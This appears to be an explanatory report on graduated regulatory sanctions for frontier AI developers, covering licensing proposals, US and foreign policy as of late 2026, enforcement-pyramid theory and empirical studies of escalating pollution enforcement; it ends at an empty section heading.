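# Graduated sanctions short of license revocation for frontier AI developers

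## What are graduated sanctions, and what permission could an AI developer lose?

Graduated sanctions are penalties that an authority applies in order of severity, moving to a harsher one when a violation persists or gets worse. A bank supervisor, for example, may publish a finding against a bank, fine it, restrict its business and finally revoke its license. Scholars of regulation draw these steps as an enforcement pyramid, with persuasion at the base and loss of permission at the tip. In AI, the idea concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws often identify these companies by the computing power they use in training, commonly more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

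Frontier AI developers generally do not hold a license that could be revoked, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from that.

### The legal terms

A license is government permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, so a firm that needs a license and has none breaks the law by operating. Most licenses come with conditions, such as a duty to report accidents, and a regulator may tighten those conditions while the license remains in force. Suspension takes the permission away for a time or until the firm fixes a stated problem, while revocation takes it away permanently.

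A civil penalty is a fine that a government can impose without a criminal conviction. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A firm that disobeys is in contempt of court, which a judge can punish with fines or, for individuals, jail. A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so a judge can punish violations in the same way.

Injunctions matter for AI because a judge may be able to order a company to stop offering a model even though the company never needed permission to offer it. But the government has to go to court and win first.

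### The sanctions in order

| Sanction | What it takes from the firm |
|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing yet, except the excuse of not having known |
| Public censure | Reputation: customers, staff and investors learn of the violation |
| Civil penalty | Money |
| Sanctions on executives | Autonomy: the firm loses its free choice of leaders, and the leaders may lose pay or a career |
| Consent decree, often with a monitor (an independent person who checks compliance) | Autonomy: a judge can enforce the firm's promises |
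| Tighter license conditions | Autonomy: the firm carries on, under stricter rules |
| Deployment restriction | Market access: the firm may not serve some users, uses, places or channels |
| Growth cap | Growth: the firm may operate but not expand past a set size or rate |
| Suspension | Permission, for a time |
| Revocation | Permission, for good |

These sanctions are only roughly ordered by severity. A fine worth a few hours of revenue may trouble a large developer less than a damning public finding, and a growth cap that lasts for years can cost more than a week's suspension.

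### The licensing proposals of 2023

Two documents from 2023 largely shaped the idea of an AI license, but they contain little about how a developer would lose one.

In the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and 22 colleagues (2023), some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out several ways to make developers keep to safety standards. The lightest was voluntary certification, which they thought would probably fall short for frontier models. The next was a supervisory authority with power to investigate and punish violations. It could "name and shame" violators, as US and EU financial regulators do when they publish their insider trading decisions, or impose heavy fines. In egregious cases, it could deny a company access to the market or, where a license was required, revoke it.

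Anderljung and colleagues' example of an egregious case involves persistent misconduct. A company repeatedly releases models that help cybercriminals and cause billions of dollars in damage. The releases break mandatory standards, and the company ignores repeated explicit instructions from the regulator. Anderljung and colleagues reserved the harshest penalties for conduct of this kind, but otherwise gave no rule for when a regulator should move from one penalty to the next.

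They treated licensing separately because a license is required before the risky act, while a penalty comes after a violation. A deployment license would work much like drug approval. The developer would show that a model meets safety standards, get permission to release it widely, and keep that permission only while it complies. They also saw a case for licensing development, because a model can be stolen before release, and a company may use it internally or never intend to release it. Approval at such an early stage is less common, but they found precedents in the special certificates that the United States requires for experimental aircraft and in its registration rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

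The paper was more cautious about licensing than its reputation might suggest. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI work, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted. They also worried that rules would be fixed too early, that regulators would lack the expertise to resist industry influence, and that regulation would give large incumbents more power.

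The second document is a one-page framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published by Blumenthal's office. It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they build sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To be licensed, companies would need programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit license applicants, state attorneys general might share its powers, and people harmed by AI could sue. The framework does not specify the size of any fine or mention suspending or revoking a license.

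It was also not settled what a license would permit. Smith (2024) pointed out in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that a government could license the computing hardware, training or deployment. In Smith's illustration, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers, while OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and later apply for another to release it. The effect of revocation would depend heavily on which license was lost. A developer that lost only its deployment license would have to stop serving customers, but it could keep the trained model and use it to build the next one. A developer that lost only its training license could not train its next model but could keep selling the current one. If a data center lost its license, every developer that rented space there might have to stop, including those that had done nothing wrong.

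### Where matters stand in December 2026

No American law requires a general license to train a frontier model. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that the president could not create a mandatory scheme without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, surveyed the possible statutes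 and found that they could not add up to a complete licensing regime. Export controls came closest to a partial one. They already require companies to get licenses to ship advanced chips to China, for example, but they generally do not cover openly published software.

American developers' binding duties come mainly from California, New York and Illinois, and they are duties to publish and report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks (a developer's written policy on catastrophic risks) and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that because companies hold most of the expertise, California lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it.

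In September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the AI industry, and the vice president used the occasion to praise cooperation over regulation (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). But the accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes, so the accord itself imposes no penalty on a company that misses the date.

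The European Union and China also do not require a license to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the largest models to notify regulators, assess risks and report serious incidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI are closer to requiring permission, because many public-facing services must undergo a security assessment and submit a filing, but the rules apply to the service rather than the training run.

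Several critics think the United States has a licensing system, although the executive order disclaims one. The government reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders do not know which models it covers. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, had made the same charge in June, when OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies at the government's request. If the critics are right, developers need a permission whose terms outsiders cannot read. Withdrawing that permission would work poorly as the most severe of a set of graduated sanctions, because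 unpublished terms do little to deter a company from breaking them.

Some bills would write a permission into statute. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with one that would bar the commercial deployment of an advanced model until it met safety criteria (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the latest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, as a full licensing regime that would require approval before any release. Congress has not passed either bill.

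### Sanctions without a license

Most of the sanctions in the table require only a legal duty and an authority with the power to enforce it, not a license. If a statute requires a developer to report serious incidents and it fails to do so, the state can publish that failure, fine the developer, or ask a court for an injunction. An authority can even exclude someone from a market without a licensing system. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which the US Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies, although nobody needs a license to be a director.

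Without licensing, three rows do disappear: tighter license conditions, suspension and revocation. The government also loses a useful default, because a licensed developer has to keep showing that it meets the standards, and the regulator may withdraw its permission if it cannot. An unlicensed developer may do whatever the law does not forbid, so the government must prove a violation and then persuade a judge that stopping the company's work is the right remedy. That can take a long time, and the models stay in use meanwhile unless the judge grants a temporary order. The court can still issue a very forceful order in the end and enforce it through contempt. But the government has no quick and final step of its own, such as withdrawing a permission that the developer knew from the start it could lose.

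Congress could pass a licensing law, but if courts treated model software or its outputs as protected speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to judicial review. Those safeguards would make revocation slower and easier to challenge.

### Sanctions and precautions

A regulator imposes a sanction in response to a violation, but it can take a precautionary measure in response to a danger even if no one broke a rule. For example, when an aviation authority grounds a type of aircraft after a crash, before investigators know the cause, it is taking a precaution, not punishing the manufacturer. If investigators later find that the manufacturer hid a defect, a fine for hiding it is a sanction.

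A sanction and a precaution can look identical from the outside, since either may stop a company from selling its product. To impose a sanction, the authority must show a breach, and it should fit the penalty to the seriousness of the breach and the firm's record. To take a precaution, it needs evidence of danger, and the measure should last as long as the danger does. The firm's good conduct is no defense against a precaution. A developer that files a false report about a harmless model deserves a sanction, but no precaution is needed. If a developer follows every rule and then finds that its model can help someone make a pathogen, the authority should take a precaution without imposing a sanction.

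Recent bills contain both precautions and penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would make developers of the most powerful systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. That power is a precaution, since an emergency can arise without any fault by the developer. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* combines a precaution with a penalty. Its pause on advanced development would apply to every developer, however careful, until a new agency had written its rules. Its "corporate death penalty" would apply only to companies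 that violated the pause or the ban.

Revocation can be a punishment or a safety measure. A regulator may revoke a deployment license because the developer lied in its application, or because new tests show that an honestly described model is too dangerous to stay in use. Deployment restrictions and growth caps can also serve either purpose, so an authority that imposes one should state which it intends. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* shows the problem with leaving this unclear. In June 2026 the government used export controls to cut off Fable, an Anthropic model, apparently after a report of a way around its safeguards. The government could not point to an agreed threshold for danger, and observers could not tell whether the action was a safety measure or an attack on a company the administration disliked.

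## Why would milder sanctions make revocation a believable threat?

A threat is credible if whoever makes it would have reason to carry it out when defied. Threats of revocation often aren't credible, because closing a large firm hurts its customers and staff as well as its owners. When that harm exceeds the harm from the violation, a sensible regulator won't revoke the license. The firm can predict this, so it has little to fear.

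*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes a fairly common predicament in which an agency's only effective power is to suspend or withdraw a license, for example by taking a television station off the air. Because that penalty is politically and morally unacceptable for all but the most extraordinary offenses, a very harsh law can lead to very little enforcement. The book compares this to juries that stop convicting when the penalty for rape is death, because they find the sentence excessive.

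Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should become harsher or milder depending on how a firm behaves. It drew on a mathematical model of enforcement and on years of fieldwork in mines, drug companies and nursing homes.

### The regulation game

The model comes from Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*. Scholz treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by taking advantage of the other but both lose if both do it. In each round a firm complies or evades, and an agency is flexible or strict. Scholz illustrated the game with rough, partly hypothetical figures based on two California air pollution cases:

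| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the firm and the agency meet only once, the firm saves money by evading the rules whether the agency is strict or lenient, and the agency cuts more pollution by being strict whether the firm complies or evades. So the firm evades and the agency is strict, although both would prefer that the firm comply and the agency be lenient.

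Repetition can make complying cheaper for the firm than evading. Suppose the agency plays tit-for-tat, starting out flexible and then copying whatever the firm did in the previous round. A firm that always complies pays $2 million a round. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first round and $3 million in every later one. Which is cheaper depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Scholz represented this with a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1, which combines the discounting of future money with the chance of another round. In today's money, in millions of dollars, complying forever costs 2/(1 − *w*) and evading forever costs 1 + 3*w*/(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is 0.5, and above that the firm does better to comply. Scholz estimated *w* at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, which makes complying cost $10 million and evading $13 million. At a *w* of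 0.3, complying costs about $2.9 million and evading about $2.3 million, so the firm does better to evade.

In this model, raising the expected penalty by the same amount for every firm, including cooperative ones, does not change whether a firm cooperates. That choice depends on the gap between how the agency treats firms that cooperate and firms that evade. Either leniency toward the first group or severity toward the second can widen the gap. In another of Scholz's examples, the agency let cooperative firms use cheaper methods that cut their compliance costs by 10 percent, and the weight on the future needed for cooperation fell from 0.67 to 0.23.

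### Firms that care about more than money

Scholz's firm wants only to minimize its costs. Braithwaite recommended the same strategy from almost the opposite view of business. In *To Punish or Persuade*, a 1985 book on coal mine safety, he argued that executives sometimes act for profit and sometimes out of a sense of responsibility, and that the same person may do both in the same month. A regulator that only persuades will fail when executives are acting for profit. One that mostly punishes will insult people who meant to comply, and they may stop trying and start looking for loopholes. Punishment is also expensive. Braithwaite wrote in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a highly punitive mining inspectorate would spend more time in court than in mines. So the regulator should persuade first, punish firms that take advantage, and forgive those that reform.

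For Scholz, forgiveness makes cooperation worthwhile, while for Braithwaite it builds a commitment to obey the law later. Ayres and Braithwaite saw the fact that such different premises both supported tit-for-tat as a sign that the policy was robust. That is reasonable, but evidence that firms respond as either theory predicts would be stronger support.

### The enforcement pyramid

The enforcement pyramid gives a regulator many more options than tit-for-tat, which has only two settings, flexible and strict. In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator begins with persuasion, even with a firm it distrusts. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, prosecutes, suspends the license, and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up the pyramid when the firm refuses to comply and back down when the firm reforms. The figure is a pyramid because most cases should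 end at the bottom.

Regulators need many levels of sanction for two reasons. The first is to match the penalty to the offense. Ayres and Braithwaite imagined a regulator facing five offenses of rising seriousness with only two sanctions, which suit the third and fourth offenses. The two mildest offenses go unpunished because the public would find either sanction excessive, and the worst is punished too lightly. The second reason is to discourage delay. Work by Langbein and Kerwin had shown that a firm may hold out even when compliance is cheap, because waiting postpones the expense and may win concessions. Penalties that keep rising while the firm waits remove the incentive to delay.

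Revocation also protects people from operators who don't respond to incentives. Some of the nursing home regulators Braithwaite interviewed described owners who let the state put them out of business rather than take orders from it. No fine would deter an owner like that, so only revoking the license protects the residents.

Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a harsher top sanction leads to more cooperation at the lower levels of enforcement. They called an agency with drastic powers and a gentle manner a "benign big gun". The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulators, some of which had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over banks. The Australian Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licenses, but commentators called its approach "regulation by raised eyebrows."

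This evidence is thin. As Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged, the data could not show whether these agencies achieved more than others, and an agency that never uses its most severe sanction, or "big gun," may simply be too close to its industry. A later article, *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, rejects the benign big gun as a general theory of how to regulate social action, because resistance movements with a violent wing succeed less often than disciplined nonviolent ones. Revoking a license is not violence, so this finding does not refute the theory for regulation, but it suggests that a more frightening final sanction can backfire.

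The force of a threat also depends on how powerful the regulator appears. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Hawkins's study of British water pollution inspectors. The inspectors could expect the courts to impose only trivial fines, so they emphasized the humiliation of appearing in court. A bluff like this can collapse quickly. In 1987 the Broadcasting Tribunal's chairman said that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger," and newspapers put the phrase in their headlines.

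### How the steps make revocation credible: an invented example

Suppose a licensed AI developer skips a required safety test on a model that thousands of businesses use. If the regulator revoked the license at once, the disruption would cost those businesses $12 billion (a made-up figure).

Tolerating the breach costs society nothing if the developer was only careless, because it will fix the problem, but a determined evader will keep cutting corners and eventually do $10 billion of harm. At first the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that the developer is an evader, so tolerance has an expected cost of $1 billion. Revocation would cost $12 billion, so the regulator will not revoke the license, and the developer knows that.

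Now suppose the regulator can take intermediate steps. It publishes its finding, orders the developer to run the test within six months, and warns customers that the license is at risk. If the developer ignores the order, the regulator fines it, bars it from taking new customers, and sets a second six-month deadline. Assume that an evader ignores any given order nine times in ten and a careless developer one time in ten. By Bayes' rule, one ignored order raises the chance that the developer is an evader from 10 to 50 percent, and a second raises it to 90 percent. Assume also that customers arrange alternatives in the meantime, halving the cost of revocation every six months.

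| Stage | Chance that the developer is an evader | Expected cost of tolerance | Cost of revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator finds the breach | 10% | $1 billion | $12 billion |
| Developer ignores the first order | 50% | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Developer ignores the second order | 90% | $9 billion | $3 billion |

By the last row of the table, the regulator has good reason to revoke the license. The developer can foresee this from the start, and if its license is worth more than the money it saved by skipping the test, it will run the test before the second deadline and keep the license. The table understates the harm of tolerating a violation, since other developers may copy a rival that gets away with it.

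The milder early sanctions must also be credible, but that is easier to achieve. A fine mostly transfers money from the developer to the government and barely affects customers, so the regulator has reason to impose one even for a modest breach.

Customers are a bigger worry, because they will not arrange alternatives if they think the regulator is bluffing. Revocation then still costs $12 billion at the last stage, against $9 billion for tolerance, so the regulator backs down. If customers had believed the threat, they would have arranged alternatives, and revocation would have cost less than tolerance. A regulator therefore cannot rely on warnings alone to bring the cost down, and may have to make the developer help its customers switch.

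The plan can also fail if the developer signs up new customers faster than old ones leave, because revocation would then disrupt more customers every month and delay would favor the developer. The example therefore bars the developer from taking new customers.

A cunning developer might also comply just before the final deadline, be forgiven, and then start another violation. For repeated episodes like this, Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed the political maxim "Forgive but never forget" from the theorist Robert Goodin. The regulator can go back to persuasion but keep the violation on record and escalate sanctions faster next time.

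### Marginal deterrence

Even a regulator willing to revoke a license over any violation would be unwise to do so. Stigler (1974, first published 1970) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. The expected penalty has to rise with the size of the offense to deter the larger theft as well as the smaller one, a principle economists call marginal deterrence.

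Suppose a developer would lose its license for reporting a safety incident two weeks late. Once it has missed the deadline, it has nothing more to lose by hiding the incident, and hiding it might save the license. Stigler noted that the state pursues bigger crimes more tenaciously, which can weaken this incentive because a bigger breach may carry a higher expected penalty even if the punishment is the same. But a cover-up is meant to lower the chance of getting caught, and a maximum penalty for every small lapse gives firms a strong motive for one.

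Marginal deterrence and responsive regulation conflict, because Stigler's penalties depend on the seriousness of the offense, while a responsive regulator's depend on the firm's attitude. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, relay Yeung's complaint that a firm that causes widespread harm may be treated gently because it cooperates, while a stubborn firm is punished severely for a minor breach. A regulator can combine the two approaches by using the seriousness of the breach to set the lowest sanction it may start with, and the firm's defiance to decide how far to escalate from there.

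### Objections and replies

Baldwin and Black say responsive regulation has been very influential worldwide, but doubt that regulators can often follow it in practice. They drew on some fifty interviews about enforcement by Britain's environment ministry. Several bodies often dealt with the same problem, as the ministry, local councils and the police did with illegal waste dumping. A firm that answers to several authorities may not know whose demands matter, or whether a friendly letter from one is any guide to how the next will act. It may then mistake patience for weakness, or mistake a routine inspection for an attack and respond with hostility.

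The obvious remedy is to appoint a lead authority and publish the steps of escalation in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to give firms plenty of warning and enough time to comply before each step. They also thought a regulator with many sanctions could benefit from a firm's uncertainty about which one it would use. It is hard to do both, and clarity seems more useful than the chance to bluff for a regulator trying to make revocation believable.

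Some firms understand the regulator's signals but do not respond, because competitors or their own culture influence them more than the regulator does. Baldwin and Black suggest that regulators start higher up the pyramid with these firms. They note that Braithwaite's later work partly does this, since it still starts with negotiation but prescribes deterrence for calculating firms and incapacitation, such as the loss of a license, for incompetent or irrational ones. Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, hypothesizes that tit-for-tat works only where regulators can align the law and the moral views of the people they regulate. If a firm thinks a rule is foolish, a penalty may only confirm its low opinion of the regulator.

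Rare contact between regulator and firm is a harder objection to answer. Ayres and Braithwaite conceded that persuasion fails when a purely profit-seeking firm expects to meet the regulator only once. Scholz cited figures showing that the US workplace safety agency had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's dairy regulator, which had a more cooperative reputation, had one for every 63.

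Some firms are too important to close, such as Baldwin and Black's example of a major utility, whose license the regulator could never realistically revoke. Intermediate steps help only if they make revoking the license less harmful than tolerating the violations. Otherwise, the real top of the regulator's pyramid is the harshest sanction it would actually use, and it would do better to strengthen that sanction than to keep threatening revocation. A regulator that is weaker than the firm can also look for allies. John Braithwaite's website describes a later pyramid of "networked escalation" for dealing with powerful corporations, and Baldwin and Black explain that he counts advocacy groups and other businesses as regulators who can make up for a weak state.

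Baldwin and Black argue that regulators should consider a firm's culture as well as its compliance, along with their own institutional limits, how enforcement tools interact, the regime's results, and changes in all of these. This is good advice, but it does not specify when a regulator should move from a fine to a suspension. They also doubt that gradual steps suit potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator may have to start with sanctions near the top of the scale.

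### Do the assumptions hold for large AI developers?

Frequent contact is the easiest condition to meet because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a regulator could assign a team to each. But the firm must also care about its future dealings with the regulator. Scholz expected firms near bankruptcy to cheat because they have little future to protect. A rich developer might reason the same way if it believed the next two years would decide who wins the market.

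The regulator must also find out what the firm did, and for AI this may be the weakest point. Scholz represented slow discovery as longer rounds. With his weight of 0.8 a year, a violation that takes three years to surface leaves a weight of about 0.51, just above the 0.5 that his pollution example requires. At four years the weight is 0.41, and the firm gains by cheating. A skipped test or a doctored report could easily stay hidden for that long unless someone audits the company or an employee speaks up. Better inspection may therefore do more than larger penalties to make the whole pyramid credible.

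Employees could also help by telling the regulator about safety problems. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors quietly point inspectors to hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix, because an inspector's order would get them the money. Safety staff at frontier developers could use a regulator in the same way if it had the power to order fixes.

Other conditions look worse. Several American states and the European Union each enforce their own rules, so the confusion that Baldwin and Black found is likely here too. The rules are also new and contested, so firms may expect weaker enforcement later, which in Scholz's model gives them less reason to cooperate now. A few large companies could also coordinate resistance more easily than hundreds of small ones, though each would gain customers if the regulator restricted a rival.

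Whether a developer is too important to close depends on its rivals. If customers can switch to a comparable model in a few weeks, revoking the developer's license may do less harm than revoking a water company's. It will do much more harm if the developer's model is far ahead of the rest, or if the government depends on it.

Finally, the pyramid needs a most severe sanction at the top. American authorities have no license to revoke, so their last resort is usually a court order. A developer considering defiance therefore has to guess what a judge would do as well as what the regulator would do.

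## Does escalating enforcement change how firms behave?

Much of the best evidence on escalation comes from pollution control. According to Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999), the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it sees, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms comply much of the time. This is known as the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who offered an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988).

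### Harrington's two groups

In Harrington's model, the law caps fines and the agency cannot inspect every firm often, so the agency sorts firms into a good group and a bad group based on their records. It inspects firms in the bad group more often and fines them more heavily than firms in the good group. A firm moves to the bad group when an inspector catches it violating the rules, and can return to the good group when an inspector finds it complying.

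A hypothetical example shows why this deters more than the fine alone. Suppose complying costs a firm $10,000 a quarter and the law caps the fine at $20,000.

| | Good group | Bad group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each quarter | 10% | 40% |
| If the inspector finds a violation | Firm moves to the bad group, with no fine | Firm pays $20,000 and stays |
| If the inspector finds compliance | Firm stays | Firm returns to the good group |

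An agency that didn't sort firms into groups might give every firm a 16 percent chance of inspection each quarter. The expected fine for violating would then be $3,200, so no firm would spend $10,000 to comply. Even at the bad group's inspection rate, the expected fine is only $8,000, so a firm that considered only the current quarter would still violate.

But firms in the bad group comply, because a firm returns to the good group once an inspector finds it complying. There, violating costs nothing until an inspector catches it again. A firm that violates in the good group and complies in the bad group spends a fifth of its time in the bad group, and its costs average $2,000 a quarter. A firm that never complies stays in the bad group once caught and pays an average of $8,000 a quarter.

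Compliance rises from zero to a fifth, although the agency still inspects 16 percent of firms each quarter. It never collects a fine, because the only firms it could fine are complying. An outsider would see some compliance and almost no punishment, as in the paradox.

As in Scholz's game, the firm has to care about the future. With these numbers, a firm that weights the next quarter at less than 40 percent of the current one will stay in the bad group and pay. The agency can get more compliance by making the bad group harder to leave, but if leaving is too hard, firms stop trying.

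The drawback is that firms in the good group violate the rules all the time, and the others comply because they hope to return to that group's lenient treatment. An agency that wants to reduce total pollution might accept this, but one that fears a single disastrous release could not.

The model also has theoretical and experimental problems. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted: A Reconsideration under Asymmetric Information* that Harrington's results rely heavily on all firms being identical and the agency knowing their costs. Heyes and Rickman explain the paradox differently, as a deal in which the agency tolerates some violations in return for more compliance elsewhere. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the two-group model in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. Participants'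 compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to limits on how well people calculate.

### High-priority violators

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of US Clean Air Act enforcement, provides the strongest evidence on real firms. When the EPA or a state agency finds a violation at a plant, the plant becomes a "regular violator". If its violations are especially serious or repeated, the agency can name it a high-priority violator, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. The plant leaves high-priority status only when it has resolved every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

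Blundell and colleagues (2018, working paper version) describe escalating enforcement at a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, causing a benzene leak, and the refinery became a high-priority violator. When it had another small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, the regulator doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

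The working paper covers 107,705 plants in the seven most polluting industrial sectors, quarter by quarter from 2007 to 2013. Regulators treated the three groups of plants very differently:

| Plant's status | Chance of an inspection each quarter | Average fine per quarter | Quarters in which the plant invested in pollution control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 4.9% |
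| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 17.5% |

High-priority violators invested more often, but they also had worse problems to fix, so this comparison can't show that escalation caused the investment. Blundell and colleagues therefore modeled each violating plant as deciding every quarter whether to invest, weighing the cost against the inspections, fines and status it can expect later. They estimated from the records how regulators respond to a plant's history, then looked for the costs to plants that best reproduced the investments plants made. For about 96 percent of plants, investing was as costly as a fine of between $218,000 and $450,000.

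Using those costs, they simulated a system without escalation, in which regular and high-priority violators pay the same fines and the high-priority label itself costs nothing. In the published article, pollution damages rise by 164 percent if total fines stay the same. Keeping damages at their actual level would require raising fines by 519 percent.

These large effects depend on letting plants differ in their costs. In the working paper, a simpler version of the model with identical plants gives an increase in damages of only about 21 percent, with a margin of error that includes no change. Escalation matters so much in the fuller version because regulators can't tell which plants are cheap to fix. Low-cost plants invest while the penalties are still mild, and the agency can save its heavy penalties for those that don't. Without escalation, the same total fines are too weak to get high-cost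 plants to invest, and the share of plants in high-priority status climbs from 1.3 to 30.1 percent. The 30.1 percent figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost 12 percentage points.

Nobody has observed the system without escalation, so these results all rest on a simulation that assumes plant operators calculate well. I still expect the direction of the effect to be right, because it requires only that operators dislike fines and inspections and can end them by investing.

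Doubling the fines for high-priority violators, by contrast, reduced average damages in the simulation only slightly, from $1.51 million to $1.47 million per plant per quarter. This counts somewhat against Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that a harsher top sanction increases cooperation at lower levels of enforcement, at least where penalties already rise steeply.

The EPA's escalation also stops well short of closing plants. Blundell and colleagues note that bankruptcy law, political pressure and legal caps limit its penalties, and that the agency would lose political support if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Their results therefore support the sanctions in the middle of the pyramid, but provide little evidence about revocation.

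### How inspectors and firms see the same penalty

Pollution regulators escalate according to a firm's formal status. Under responsive regulation, officials have the harder task of judging a firm's attitude and adjusting to it. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, surveyed large Australian businesses about how the competition regulator had reacted to them during an investigation and how they had reacted in turn. In 2004 and 2005, 999 businesses answered the survey.

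Nielsen and Parker found little evidence that the regulator practiced tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found limited evidence that firms' behavior improved, but their attitudes did not. They also tested a gentler "restorative justice" version of the theory and found clearer effects on attitudes but none on behavior. These results cast doubt on the hope that one strategy will both deter cynical firms and win over well-meaning ones.

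Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to compare firms by their opinion of the regulator. The minority of firms that saw it as both strong and fair had better attitudes to compliance and managed compliance better. A firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its view of the regulator. The survey also can't show whether firms' views of the regulator affect their compliance or the reverse, because a firm that already complies has less reason to think the regulator unfair.

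Mascini and van Wijk found in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (2009) that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases. Their earlier Dutch report, *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* (2008), gives the details. A researcher followed 17 inspectors on visits to 106 businesses. In a training exercise, 23 inspectors considered the same fictional business and proposed 11 different responses, ranging from two warnings to more than €2,000 in fines. Across the exercise, one team imposed a fine in 86 percent of cases and a neighboring team in 26 percent. The two teams also disagreed about whether Peking duck had to be refrigerated. One restaurant owner asked an inspector on arrival which team he came from.

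Business owners often saw more hostility than the inspectors intended. Inspectors saw a warning or fine as one part of a visit spent mostly on friendly advice, but many owners took it as a judgment of the whole relationship. At one snack bar, an almost cozy inspection ended in a tirade about the authority and the rule of law after the owner was fined over a temperature limit. Mascini and van Wijk worry that tit-for-tat enforcement can then escalate, as each side responds to the hostility it perceives in the other.

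Inspectors also held back from imposing fines they thought were justified, because they expected the office that processed fines to reject them. Several other Dutch regulators had adopted the enforcement pyramid as policy but still set fines mainly by the seriousness, duration and damage of the violation. *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh 2009) found a similar gap between theory and practice at Australia's securities regulator. Responsive regulation may therefore show weak results partly because regulators seldom carry it out.

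Some regulators have started with strict enforcement and relaxed it later. Regulatory Frontlines' blog post *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes a study of energy efficiency rules in China's Jiangsu province. Local officials enforced the new rules strictly at first, which made clear that they were in force, and became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply.

### Reviews of the evidence

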